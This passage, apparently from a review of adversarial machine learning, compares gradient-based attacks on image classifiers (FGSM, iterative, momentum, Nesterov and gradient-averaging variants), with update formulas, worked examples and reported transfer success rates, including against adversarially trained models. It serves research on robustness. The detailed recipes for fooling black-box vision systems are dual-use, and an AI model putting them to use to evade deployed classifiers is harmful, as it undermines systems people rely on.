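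Dong and colleagues also proposed that networks trained on the same task have similar decision boundaries around an image, but that each has small exceptional regions where it alone gives a wrong label. They suggest that I-FGSM transfers less because it follows the sign of the gradient at every step and can end up in one of these regions, which they describe as a poor local maximum of the loss. The resulting image fools the surrogate almost every time but transfers poorly to other networks.

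Dong and colleagues' supporting evidence is indirect. They computed the cosine similarity between successive updates, a measure of how closely their directions agree, and found it lower for I-FGSM than for MI-FGSM over 1,000 images. An attack circling a narrow peak would produce low similarity, but so would any attack whose gradient signs keep changing, even without a peak. They acknowledge a second interpretation, that steadier updates produce a larger total perturbation and that this larger size helps transfer.

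Tao and colleagues tracked the loss on ResNet-50 and on an unseen transformer-based model as the number of steps grew, and concluded that both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM overfit. But they identify overfitting by a fall in black-box success, so the term mostly describes the decline they set out to explain. They attribute the overfitting partly to step sizes that do not shrink during the attack.

Wu and colleagues found more direct evidence that some directions work only on the surrogate. For one image, they split ResNet-34's gradient into the part that persisted when they averaged over many noisy copies of the image, and the remainder. A small change to the image along either part fooled ResNet-34. A small change along the averaged part also fooled DenseNet-121, but even a large change along the remainder did not. They attribute the remainder to fine-grained noise in the gradient, which differs from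 network to network. One image is weak evidence for a general claim, but they also found, across 5,000 images, that averaging brought the surrogate's gradient closer to the victim's.

Wu and colleagues' VGG results also fit the overfitting account. When images crafted on VGG-16 were tested on VGG-13, the success rate rose from 61.9% with FGSM to 91.1% with the five-step attack. When they were tested on ResNet-18, it fell from 35.2% to 26.1%. Both tests used the same step size, number of steps and budget, so neither step size nor cancellation alone can explain why success rose on one network and fell on the other. The extra steps apparently fitted the image to features that VGG networks share and ResNets lack. Wu and colleagues conclude that whether one step or several works better depends on how similar the two networks are.

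Attacks with 100 steps transferred better than attacks with five in both directions between DenseNet-121 and VGG-13. Overfitting does not explain this result, because if each further step made the image more specific to the surrogate, the longest attack should have transferred worst.

### Cancellation and the size of the perturbation

The smaller total perturbation could explain at least part of the loss more simply than overfitting does. Kurakin and colleagues found, when they doubled ε, that victim models are much more sensitive to the size of the perturbation than the surrogate is. An attack that uses a fifth of its budget on average can therefore still fool the surrogate nearly every time but lose much of its effect on other models.

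Cancellation also helps to make sense of the conflicting experiments. The total distance that a pixel could travel if all its steps agreed is α times T. Dividing that by ε shows how much room an attack has for reversals:

| Experiment | ε | α | T | αT/ε | I-FGSM compared with FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 16 | 1.6 | 10 | 1.0 | worse in 10 of 12 undefended pairings |
| Kurakin and colleagues | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 | worse in all 12 pairings |
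| Wu and colleagues, short attack | 15 | 5 | 5 | 1.7 | better in 22 of 30 pairings |
| Wu and colleagues, long attack | 15 | 1 | 100 | 6.7 | better in both comparable pairings |

I-FGSM did worse than FGSM where it had little room to make up for sign reversals and better where it had more. Even if every sign were random, the average pixel in Wu and colleagues' short attack would use 56% of its budget, compared with 25% in Dong and colleagues' setting. In the long attack, a slight bias towards one sign can add up. A pixel whose gradient is positive 55% of the time would drift upwards by about 10 levels in 100 steps of one level, but by only 1.6 levels in ten steps of 1.6. The networks also differ between these experiments, so the table supports the cancellation account but does not prove it.

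Perturbation size cannot fully explain transferability either. FGSM moves nearly every pixel to its limit, so its perturbation is already about as large as the budget permits. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* concludes that if size alone determined transfer, I-FGSM could never outperform FGSM. When I-FGSM does transfer better, its perturbation must have a better direction.

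Zhang and colleagues provide a second counterexample. They made each step proportional to the gradient instead of its sign, and compared the attacks on targeted transfer from three surrogates to a fourth network. I-FGSM changed pixels by 3.2 levels on average and succeeded 0.8% of the time, while their version changed them by 3.8 levels and succeeded 5.0% of the time. MI-FGSM changed them by 9.8 levels but succeeded only 3.5% of the time. All these rates are low, but the extra 0.6 levels can hardly explain a sixfold improvement.

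Their paper is sometimes relevant to the case against overfitting but does not argue it directly. It mentions overfitting only as the usual explanation and then proposes another, that the sign function makes small gradient entries count as much as large ones. An entry close to zero changes sign easily, so its direction is unreliable, yet I-FGSM moves that pixel as far as any other. This is how a gradient of −1 cancels a gradient of +3 in the two-pixel example. Unreliable signs would also produce the cancellation, so the two explanations are closely linked.

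Their attack also fooled the surrogates more often than I-FGSM did (96.2% against 91.2%), and this did not reduce transfer. The result counts against a simple version of the overfitting account and against the inverse relationship that Kurakin and colleagues had suggested between success on the surrogate and transfer. However, attacking several surrogates at once may itself limit overfitting, and with several surrogates even plain I-FGSM can transfer better than FGSM.

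Both cancellation between steps and directions specific to the surrogate seem to reduce transfer. Cancellation probably accounts for much of the decline when α = ε/T, because adding steps then shrinks the perturbation. Surrogate-specific directions matter most when the victim has a very different architecture, as in the attacks from VGG networks to ResNets. A cleaner test would take finished I-FGSM images and move every changed pixel to its limit in the direction it had already moved. This would restore the perturbation's size without computing another gradient, so any gain in transfer would come from size alone, and any remaining deficit relative to FGSM would come from the choice of directions.

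## Momentum

I-FGSM chooses each step from the latest gradient alone, so a weak gradient can undo the step from a strong one. Momentum iterative FGSM (MI-FGSM) instead uses a running sum of all the gradients so far. Dong and colleagues took the idea from an optimisation technique Boris Polyak published in 1964. The technique carries part of the earlier movement into each new step, which helps a search pass through narrow valleys and over small humps. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, MI-FGSM, run on several surrogates at once, won both attack tracks of the NIPS 2017 contest.

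### The update, step by step

The attack starts from the original image, x₀ = x, with an empty sum, g₀ = 0. Each of the T steps then applies

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

In order, the attacker does the following:

1. Pass the current image x_t through the surrogate and compute the gradient of the loss, as in I-FGSM.
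2. Divide the gradient by its L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. After the division, the absolute values add up to 1.
3. Multiply the previous sum g_t by the decay factor μ and add the normalised gradient.
4. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of the new sum's sign.

Dong and colleagues set α = ε/T in their paper, and their conference poster shows the same update with clipping after each step. Compared with I-FGSM, the momentum attack adds only some arithmetic on each pixel value and one stored array the size of the image.

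In ordinary optimisation, momentum also affects the length of each step, because similar gradients accumulate. The sign function removes that effect here. Pixels with running sums of 0.1 and 5 both move by α, so momentum can change only a pixel's direction.

### Why the gradients need normalising

I-FGSM does not need to normalise gradients because it uses only their sign, which does not depend on their scale. A momentum attack adds gradients from successive iterations, so their relative scale determines how much each one contributes to the sum. Dong and colleagues normalised the gradients because they noticed that this scale varies between iterations.

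With cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient is likely to vary between steps. A network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p_k for each wrong class k and p_y − 1 for the true class y, so its absolute values add up to 2(1 − p_y). This total is 0.02 when the surrogate gives the true class a probability of 99%, and 1.98 once the attack has reduced that probability to 1%. Backpropagation multiplies these values by the derivatives of the network's layers, so the pixel gradients tend to grow by a similar factor. Without normalisation, a gradient from late in the attack could contribute about a hundred times as much to the running sum as the first one, and the sum would mostly reflect the last few steps.

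Dong and colleagues say that any measure of the gradient's length would work in place of the L1 norm. Other norms would change the weights slightly, since a gradient concentrated on a few pixels has a small L1 norm relative to its Euclidean length.

### What the decay factor controls

Let ĝ₁ be the normalised gradient from the first step, ĝ₂ the one from the second, and so on. The direction of step t is then

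$$\text{sign}\left(\hat g_t + \mu\, \hat g_{t-1} + \mu^2 \hat g_{t-2} + \dots + \mu^{t-1} \hat g_1\right)$$

With μ = 0, only the latest gradient counts, and the attack is identical to I-FGSM. With μ = 1, all gradients so far have equal weight, and each pixel moves in the direction of their plain average. Values between 0 and 1 give older gradients less weight than newer ones, and values above 1 give them more. The following table shows the newest and oldest gradients' shares of the total weight at the last of ten steps.

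| μ | Newest gradient | Oldest gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 6% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 6% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 50% |

MI-FGSM is identical to I-FGSM when μ = 0. As μ grows without limit, the first gradient determines the direction of all ten steps, and the final image is the one FGSM produces with a single gradient.

Some optimisers use an exponential moving average instead of a decayed sum:

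$$m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + (1-\mu)\, \hat g_{t+1}$$

The updates for m and g give exactly the same attack if m₀ and g₀ are both zero and μ is below 1. Multiplying the update for g by (1 − μ) gives the update for m, so m_t always equals (1 − μ)g_t. Since 1 − μ is positive, m_t and g_t have the same sign, and the attack uses only the sign at each step.

The equivalence fails at μ = 1, where the moving average gives no weight to new gradients and stays at zero, whereas the sum works normally. It can also fail if the average starts from the first gradient instead of zero, because that gradient's weight relative to the others is then 1/(1 − μ) times as large, or ten times as large when μ = 0.9.

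### The two-pixel example with momentum

In the two-pixel example, the four gradients for pixels A and B are (3, −1), (−1, 3), (2, 2) and (−1, 2). Their L1 norms are 4, 4, 4 and 3, so the normalised gradients are (0.75, −0.25), (−0.25, 0.75), (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.33, 0.67). With μ = 1 and α = 4, the sums and pixel values are as follows:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
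| Running sum for A | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Running sum for B | 0 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Pixel A | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 116 |
| Pixel B | 100 | 96 | 100 | 104 | 108 |

Pixel A now uses its whole budget of 16, whereas I-FGSM returned it to 100. The two weak negative gradients reduce its sum but never make it negative. Pixel B ends at +8, as it did with I-FGSM. Its first gradient pointed the wrong way, and at that point there was no earlier gradient to correct it. (Momentum warm-up, which builds up a sum before the first real step, addresses this weakness.)

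A small μ has no effect here. With μ = 0.2, the sums for A are 0.75, −0.10, 0.48 and −0.24, so A alternates between 104 and 100 and finishes at 100. It finishes at 108 once μ exceeds one third, and at 116 once μ exceeds about 0.56. A very large μ does harm. With μ = 4, the first gradient keeps the sum for B negative throughout, so the pixels finish at 116 and 84, as they do with FGSM.

Normalisation removes differences in scale between gradients. Suppose the fourth gradient in the example were ten times as large, (−10, 20), because the surrogate had become confident in a wrong class. If the attack added raw gradients with μ = 1, the sum for A would fall from 4 to −6, and A's last step would be downward, so A would end at +8. With normalisation, the factor of ten disappears and A still reaches +16.

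### Transfer from a single surrogate

Dong and colleagues compared the three attacks in the usual setting of 1,000 images, ε = 16 and T = 10, with μ = 1 for MI-FGSM. These are the success rates for images built on Inception v3:

| Model | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (surrogate) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
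| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Three adversarially trained models, average | 9.0% | 6.0% | 12.7% |

Momentum more than doubled I-FGSM's transfer rate without lowering its success rate on the surrogate, and the other surrogates gave similar results. Over all 12 pairings of a surrogate with a normally trained victim, MI-FGSM averaged 52.4%, roughly twice the average of either FGSM or I-FGSM. It also beat both in all 12 pairings with an adversarially trained victim, but averaged only 17.0%.

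Other groups have reproduced the gap. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) used the same settings with a new set of 1,000 images. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, they measured success rates of 25.7% for FGSM, 20.3% for I-FGSM and 44.5% for MI-FGSM. In *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum* (Wang, Yan and Wei, 2022), momentum raised the rate from 21.9% to 47.9% for transfer from Inception v3 to Inception-ResNet v2, and from 18.1% to 43.6% in the opposite direction.

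Absolute rates on defended models agree less well. Against one adversarially trained Inception v3, Dong and colleagues measured a rate of 15.2% for MI-FGSM, while Wang, Yan and Wei measured 30.7% with the same surrogate, budget, number of steps and μ. Both groups used only images that every model classified correctly, so clean accuracy cannot explain the gap. The model files or image preparation may have differed. Within each paper, though, MI-FGSM's rate on this model was more than twice that of I-FGSM.

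Dong and colleagues raised ε while keeping α at 1, so a larger budget meant more steps. Success on ResNet-152 grew fastest for MI-FGSM. An attacker using MI-FGSM can therefore reach a given success rate with a smaller, less visible perturbation.

### The best value of μ

To choose μ, Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, keeping ε at 16 and T at 10. The success rate on each of the three normally trained victim models rose until μ was about 1, then fell.

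A peak in the middle makes sense because I-FGSM and FGSM, the attacks at the two extremes, transfer much worse. Near μ = 1, the attack uses its ten gradients most evenly. At μ = 2, the last step gives the first gradient slightly more weight than the other nine together, so most of the later computation has little influence.

The best value of μ may depend on the number of steps. With T = 10, the weights at μ = 0.9 and μ = 1.1 are fairly even. Over 100 steps, μ = 0.9 would leave the first gradient with almost no weight by the end, and μ = 1.1 would give it more than 10,000 times the weight of the last. The sweep covers only ten steps and one surrogate, so it supports μ = 1 for the usual test bed but not necessarily for long attacks.

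*A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) also reports a peak at μ = 1, for a different kind of attack that succeeds when the model keeps the original label of an altered image. The sign-based version succeeded 81% of the time at μ = 0 and 99% at μ = 1 on the model whose gradients it used, and did worse above 1. This white-box result is not direct evidence about transfer, but it suggests that μ near 1 can also help with the optimisation itself when the attack without momentum succeeds less than 100% of the time.

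### Steadier directions

Dong and colleagues attribute the better transfer to steadier updates. As evidence, they report that successive steps have a higher cosine similarity in MI-FGSM than in I-FGSM. For sign steps, this similarity is 1 − 2r, where r is the share of pixel values that reverse direction from one step to the next, so a similarity of 0.5 means that a quarter of them reversed.

Much of this difference arises because two successive running sums in MI-FGSM contain the same gradients except for the newest one, so their signs would often agree even if the gradients were pure noise. Suppose each entry of each normalised gradient were an independent random number, as likely to be negative as positive. I-FGSM's successive steps would then have a similarity of about 0. For MI-FGSM with μ = 1, the similarity between the first two steps would be 0.5, and if the noise were Gaussian it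 would reach about 0.8 by the tenth step. A high similarity therefore does not show that the loss keeps rising in the direction that momentum produces.

Wang, Yan and Wei provide evidence that is less open to this objection. At each step, their attack, SMI-FGSM, averages the gradients from 12 randomly padded and resized copies of the current image, and it uses no gradients from earlier steps. Its directions at successive steps were more similar than I-FGSM's, which cannot be a result of reusing old gradients. When transferred from Inception v3 to Inception-ResNet v2, the attack succeeded 53.8% of the time, compared with 21.9% for I-FGSM and 47.9% for MI-FGSM. Steadier directions therefore seem to go with better transfer even without momentum, although this attack needs 12 times as many gradient computations.

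### Better maxima or larger perturbations

Dong and colleagues' main explanation for why steadier updates improve transfer is that momentum carries the image past poor local maxima where I-FGSM can get stuck. When I-FGSM crosses a narrow peak in the loss, the gradient reverses and the next step moves the image back. In MI-FGSM, earlier gradients outweigh the reversal for a while, so the image can continue to a broader region that other networks share.

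Showing directly that momentum helps the attack escape narrow peaks would require measurements of the loss around the finished images, which they do not report. If I-FGSM stops on such peaks, adding a little random noise to its images should reduce the surrogate's loss more than adding the same noise to MI-FGSM's images.

Their alternative explanation is that steadier updates increase the perturbation's L2 norm, or Euclidean length. They do not report the norms, but Zhang, Karjauv and colleagues found that the average pixel changed about three times as much with momentum as without it, which supports the premise.

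Momentum would produce a difference of about this size even if the gradients were random. Under the same noise assumption, with T = 10, ε = 16 and μ = 1, the average pixel would end about 3.9 levels from its original value with I-FGSM and about 10.7 levels with MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM adds up the gradients, and a random sum that has moved away from zero tends to keep the same sign for several steps, so the pixel keeps moving in the same direction.

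Perturbation size cannot fully explain why MI-FGSM transfers better than the iterative attack, because FGSM's perturbation is larger still and transferred little more than half as often as MI-FGSM's. Another experiment by Dong and colleagues supports this. They limited the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of the change to each pixel, and took steps proportional to the gradient, or to the running sum of gradients, rather than to its sign. The limit was the length of a perturbation that moves every pixel by 16. Over the 12 pairings with normally trained victims, the average success rate was 42.5% for the one-step attack, 42.3% for the iterative attack and 68.5% for the momentum attack.

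The one-step attack in that experiment uses the whole permitted length, and the momentum attack can't exceed it, so the momentum attack's 26-point lead over the one-step attack must come from a better direction. Its lead over the iterative attack could come from direction, size or both, because alternating steps cancel under this limit too.

A simpler explanation for the better direction, which doesn't depend on local maxima, is that each gradient is a noisy indication of which way a pixel should move, and the sum of several is more reliable than any one of them. Suppose the average of a pixel's gradient entries is positive but only a quarter as large as their standard deviation. With Gaussian noise, a single entry has the right sign about 60% of the time, while the sum of ten has it about 79% of the time. If the average reflects features that many networks share and the noise is specific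 to the surrogate, the sum should also transfer better. Consistent with this explanation, Wu and colleagues found that averaging over noisy copies brought the surrogate's gradient closer to the victim's.

The direction and size of the perturbation probably both contribute to MI-FGSM's advantage. Its perturbation is larger than I-FGSM's and better directed than FGSM's, and neither difference alone would explain why it beats both. The explanation that momentum helps the attack escape poor maxima is plausible but is the least tested of the three.

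### The Nesterov variant

MI-FGSM computes each gradient at the current image, although the running sum already gives a good idea of where the image will move next. A method by Jiadong Lin and colleagues called NI-FGSM computes the gradient further along that path. It adapts a 1983 optimisation technique by Yurii Nesterov. Wang, Lin and colleagues write its update as

$$\tilde x_t = x_t + \alpha\, \mu\, g_t, \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(\tilde x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(\tilde x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

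The attacker first moves the image along the running sum to a temporary look-ahead point, x̃_t, and adds the gradient at that point to the sum. The actual step still starts from x_t. The attacker can therefore detect one step earlier that the loss is about to bend downwards.

The look-ahead adds no gradient computations because NI-FGSM computes the gradient at the look-ahead point instead of at x_t, so ten steps still require ten gradients. When μ = 0, the look-ahead point is the current image, and NI-FGSM becomes I-FGSM, as MI-FGSM does.

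In the two-pixel example with μ = 1, the first step moves the pixels to 104 and 96 and leaves a running sum of (0.75, −0.25). MI-FGSM computes its second gradient at (104, 96). NI-FGSM first adds 4 × (0.75, −0.25) = (3, −1) and computes its second gradient at (107, 95). Because the example uses the same four gradients for every method, it cannot show whether moving this point helps.

On a full-sized image, the published formula for NI-FGSM makes the look-ahead too small to matter. After division by the L1 norm, the 268,203 entries of a normalised gradient average less than 0.000004 in absolute value. Even if all the gradients agreed, the look-ahead at the last of ten steps would move the average pixel by only about 0.00005 levels, far too little to change the gradient noticeably. The gains that researchers report imply that their programs scale the gradient differently, most likely by dividing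 by the mean absolute value rather than the sum. This makes no difference to MI-FGSM, because a constant factor does not affect signs, but it would increase NI-FGSM's look-ahead at the last step to roughly 5 to 14 levels on average, depending on how well the gradients agree. The actual step is only 1.6 levels.

The equivalence between a decayed sum and a moving average fails for NI-FGSM. The moving average is (1 − μ) times the decayed sum, which shortens the look-ahead and can change the gradients.

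Wang, Lin and colleagues question whether the running sum is the best direction for the look-ahead, because it contains so much old information. Their PI-FGSM looks ahead along the previous gradient alone and also needs one gradient per step. Its attacks transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4 60.2% of the time, compared with 51.9% for NI-FGSM. The difference may not be due to direction alone, because PI-FGSM uses the raw gradient without normalising it, which also changes the distance to the look-ahead point.

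### Separating the look-ahead from scale invariance

Lin and colleagues introduced NI-FGSM and the scale-invariant method (SIM), and combined the two. At each step, SIM averages the gradients from five copies of the image, with pixel values multiplied by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so it needs five times as many gradient computations. Results for the combined attack cannot show how much each method contributes.

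Wang, Lin and colleagues tested the two parts separately by adding SIM to plain MI-FGSM. The averages below are for adversarial images generated with Inception v3. The normally trained target models are Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-101.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Three normally trained victims | Three adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 10 | 18.3% | 4.1% |
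| MI-FGSM | 10 | 40.9% | 11.2% |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 47.8% | 10.8% |
| PI-FGSM | 10 | 56.1% | 12.0% |
| MI-FGSM with SIM | 50 | 66.9% | 26.8% |

On normally trained victims, the look-ahead raised MI-FGSM's success rate by about 7 percentage points and scale invariance (SIM) raised it by 26. On adversarially trained victims, SIM more than doubled the success rate, while the look-ahead made almost no difference. Most of the combined attack's strength therefore seems to come from SIM, which takes five times as much computation. The look-ahead gives a smaller gain but adds no computation.

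The look-ahead's gain against normally trained victims is fairly consistent across surrogates. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (Wang and He, 2021) compares MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM on four surrogates without transforming the image. NI-FGSM did better in 11 of the 12 pairings with normally trained victims, with an average success rate of 54.0%, against 48.7% for MI-FGSM. With adversarially trained victims, it did worse in 9 of 12 pairings and averaged 14.2%, against 14.8% for MI-FGSM.

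Kun He co-wrote the original NI-FGSM paper and both of these comparisons. Wang, Yan and Wei, an unrelated group, found that NI-FGSM raised the success rate from 47.9% to 54.3% when attacks were transferred from Inception v3 to Inception-ResNet v2, but only from 43.6% to 45.8% in the opposite direction. They also found gains of 0.5 to 4.6 points on adversarially trained victim models, where the other two comparisons showed none.

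The gain from the look-ahead largely disappears when the attack also transforms the image. Wang and He combined each method with SIM, random resizing and padding, and a smoothing of the gradient that approximates averaging over shifted copies. On normally trained victims, the average success rates were almost equal, at 83.2% for MI-FGSM and 83.1% for NI-FGSM. On adversarially trained victims, NI-FGSM was worse in all 12 pairings and averaged 61.6%, compared with 67.0% for MI-FGSM. Wang, Yan and Wei used a similar combination on Inception v3 and found smaller differences, from 2.8 points in MI-FGSM's favour to 1.8 in NI-FGSM's. An attacker who uses only the surrogate's plain gradients can expect the look-ahead to help against normally trained victims, but one who already averages over transformed copies has little reason to add it.

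## Averaging and accumulating gradients from several points

MI-FGSM adds up gradients from successive points along the image's path. An attacker can also compute several gradients around one image before moving it at all. Some papers call this averaging and others accumulating, but the two give the same sign step:

$$\text{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\right) = \text{sign}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\right)$$

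Dividing the sum of N gradients by N makes every entry smaller but does not change its sign. The L1 normalisation in a momentum attack also cancels the division. Attacks that combine the same number of gradients therefore differ in where they compute the gradients, how much weight they give each one, and whether they update the image between gradient computations.

The identity holds only if nothing else enters the sign function. If the attack adds another term, such as the gradient at the current image, dividing the sum by N changes its weight relative to that term. The order of operations also matters. In the two-pixel example, an attack that averaged the signs of the gradients, rather than taking the sign of their average, would leave pixel A where it started, as I-FGSM did.

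The names of these attacks do not consistently match their formulas. Wu and colleagues call their averaging attack "variance-reduced". Wang, Lin and colleagues describe accumulating the gradients of sampled points, but their formula divides by N, so it computes an average. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SAMI-FGSM*, use "stochastic gradient accumulation" for a sum without the division. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information*, accumulate gradients over several steps, as MI-FGSM does. A label such as "averaged FGSM" or "accumulated FGSM" therefore identifies an attack only when its formula is also given.

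### One step from an averaged gradient

In the simplest case, the attacker makes N copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, averages the gradients at these noisy copies and takes one step of ε from the original:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x+\xi_i,\, y)\right), \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The attacker adds the noise ξ_i, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, only to the copies used to compute gradients, not to the finished image. These copies may lie outside the perturbation budget because the victim never receives them. The attack needs N gradients. It is identical to FGSM when there is one copy and no noise.

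Suppose the four gradients in the two-pixel example come from four noisy copies of the original image. They sum to +3 for pixel A and +6 for pixel B, so both pixels move by +16, from 100 to 116. FGSM left them at 116 and 84, and MI-FGSM at 116 and 108. The averaged attack does better on B because it uses all four gradients before moving either pixel. If the average gradient, (0.75, 1.5), describes the neighbourhood well, the linear approximation predicts that the averaged step raises the loss by 36 and that FGSM's step lowers it by 12.

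Wu and colleagues tested this attack on ImageNet with N = 20, σ = 15 levels and ε = 15. Over 20 pairings of five networks, the average success rate was 39.5% for FGSM and 65.0% for the averaged version, which did better in every pairing. Both attacks move nearly every pixel by the full ε, so the gain must come from better signs rather than a larger perturbation.

Averaging barely helped when the surrogate was poor. On CIFAR-10, with N = 100, it raised the success rate for transfer from a ResNet to a DenseNet from 71.6% to 90.0%. When the surrogate was LeNet, an older and simpler network with 76.9% test accuracy, the rate on the same DenseNet rose only from 28.7% to 29.0%. Wu and colleagues suggest that LeNet's decision boundary is too different from those of the more accurate networks, a problem that removing noise from its gradient would not correct.

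### Averaging at every step

The iterative version computes a new average at each step:

$$G_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x_t+\xi_i,\, y), \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(G_t)\right\}$$

Wu and colleagues compared two attacks that each used 100 gradients. One took five steps of 5 levels, averaging the gradients of 20 noisy copies at each step, and the other was a plain iterative attack with 100 steps of one level. The averaged attack had the higher success rate in all 20 pairings, with an average of 71.6% against 47.4%. The number of gradients can't explain this gap, but the attacks differed in step size as well as averaging.

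The one-step averaged attack needs only 20 gradients, but it beat the 100-step plain attack in all of the 20 pairings except the two between VGG-13 and VGG-19. Going from one averaged step to five took five times the computation and raised the average success rate by less than 7 percentage points. For attacks from the VGG networks to ResNets and DenseNet-121, the average fell slightly, from 50.6% with one step to 49.4% with five.

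Momentum can use averaged gradients instead of single ones. The rates below, shown with the number of gradients each attack needs, come from several experiments by Wu and colleagues.

| Attack | Gradients per image | DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 | VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 53.0% | 23.0% |
| Momentum, 5 steps | 5 | 68.7% | 28.4% |
| Averaged, 1 step | 20 | 72.5% | 48.4% |
| Plain iterative, 100 steps | 100 | 62.2% | 24.1% |
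| Averaged, 5 steps | 100 | 82.2% | 49.2% |
| Averaged with momentum, 5 steps | 100 | 86.7% | 60.9% |

The experiments used different random sets of 5,000 images, and the rate for the same attack varied by as much as 5 points between sets. Larger differences are still informative. Five momentum steps came close to the one-step averaged attack with a quarter of the computation when DenseNet-121 was the source model, but were 20 points behind it when the source was VGG-13.

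In the direct comparison of the momentum and averaged attacks, the mean over six pairings was 58% for momentum alone, 70% for averaging alone and 81% for both. Adding momentum to the averaged attack therefore gained 11 points with almost no extra computation, since it needs no further gradients.

### Correcting the gradient with the previous neighbourhood

VMI-FGSM, the variance-tuning attack of Wang and He, keeps the gradient at the current image and adds a correction from the previous one:

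$$v_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x_{t-1}+r_i,\, y) - \nabla_x J(x_{t-1}, y)$$

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y) + v_t}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y) + v_t\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Each entry of r_i is a uniform random number between −βε and +βε. With β = 1.5 and ε = 16, the attack samples up to 24 levels either side of each pixel's value. The term v_t, which Wang and He call the gradient variance, is the difference between an average gradient and a single gradient, not a statistical variance.

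The first step has no previous image, so v₀ is zero and the image moves as it does in MI-FGSM. The attack then computes 20 more gradients around the starting point for the next correction. Each later step also needs one gradient at the current image and 20 around it, so ten steps take 210 gradients. The last 20 have no effect because no step follows them.

The correction makes more sense when combined with momentum. Write G_t for the single gradient at x_t and A_t for the average around it. Each step after the first contributes G_t + A_{t−1} − G_{t−1} to the running sum. With μ = 1 and the normalisation left out, almost all the single gradients cancel:

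$$\sum_{t=0}^{k} (G_t + v_t) = G_k + A_0 + A_1 + \dots + A_{k-1}$$

VMI-FGSM is roughly a momentum attack on neighbourhood averages, plus a single gradient from the current image. The single gradients from earlier images cancel only approximately, because the attack rescales each contribution before adding it.

VMI-FGSM had an average success rate of 70.3%, compared with 48.7% for MI-FGSM, over the same 12 normally trained pairings that Wang and He used for the Nesterov comparison. On adversarially trained victims, the averages were 35.0% and 14.8%. VMI-FGSM used 210 gradients in this comparison, while MI-FGSM used only 10.

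The gain from variance tuning shrinks when both attacks also use SIM, random resizing and gradient smoothing. In that setting, it raised the average success rate from 83.2% to 86.3% on normally trained victim models and from 67.0% to 76.4% on adversarially trained ones. Averaging over noisy copies and averaging over transformed copies seem to have partly the same effect.

### Sampling along the previous gradient

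EMI-FGSM, the enhanced momentum attack of Wang, Lin and colleagues, samples points on a line through the current image instead of scattering them around it:

$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x_t + c_i\, \bar g_{t-1},\, y), \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\bar g_t}{\|\bar g_t\|_1}$$

The attack samples points along a line in the direction of ḡ_{t−1}, the average gradient from the previous step. The coefficients c_i are 11 equally spaced numbers from −7 to 7, so the points lie on both sides of the current image. The attack then moves the image by α along the sign of the running sum, as in MI-FGSM. Ten steps require 110 gradients, although at the first step there is no earlier gradient, so all 11 points coincide with the original image and a program could compute that gradient once.

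Using a sum instead of an average would put the sampled points 11 times as far away, because ḡ also sets their distance. Normalisation removes this factor only from the momentum update. The range of ±7 does not correspond to a fixed number of pixel levels, because the formula multiplies it by a raw gradient whose size varies.

For adversarial images built on Inception v3, EMI-FGSM averaged 67.4% on three normally trained victim models, compared with 40.9% for MI-FGSM. On adversarially trained victims, the averages were 17.0% and 11.2%. PI-FGSM, which samples one point along the previous gradient, averaged 56.1% on the normally trained models with 10 gradients. EMI-FGSM used 100 more gradients and gained about 11 points over PI-FGSM.

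Wang, Lin and colleagues also tried sampling along the running sum, which worked considerably less well. Random sampling around the image did worse than EMI-FGSM on normally trained victim models but slightly better on adversarially trained ones. However, their random points lay within α of the image, only 1.6 levels in either direction, compared with 24 in VMI-FGSM, so the test does not show that sampling along a line is better than sampling randomly from a larger neighbourhood.

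The two papers' results for Inception v3 can be compared indirectly because their MI-FGSM baselines are within a point of each other. VMI-FGSM averaged almost the same as EMI-FGSM on normally trained victims (66.7%) and 10 points higher on adversarially trained ones (27.2%). EMI-FGSM, which samples along a line, needed about half as many gradients but seems less effective against adversarially trained victims.

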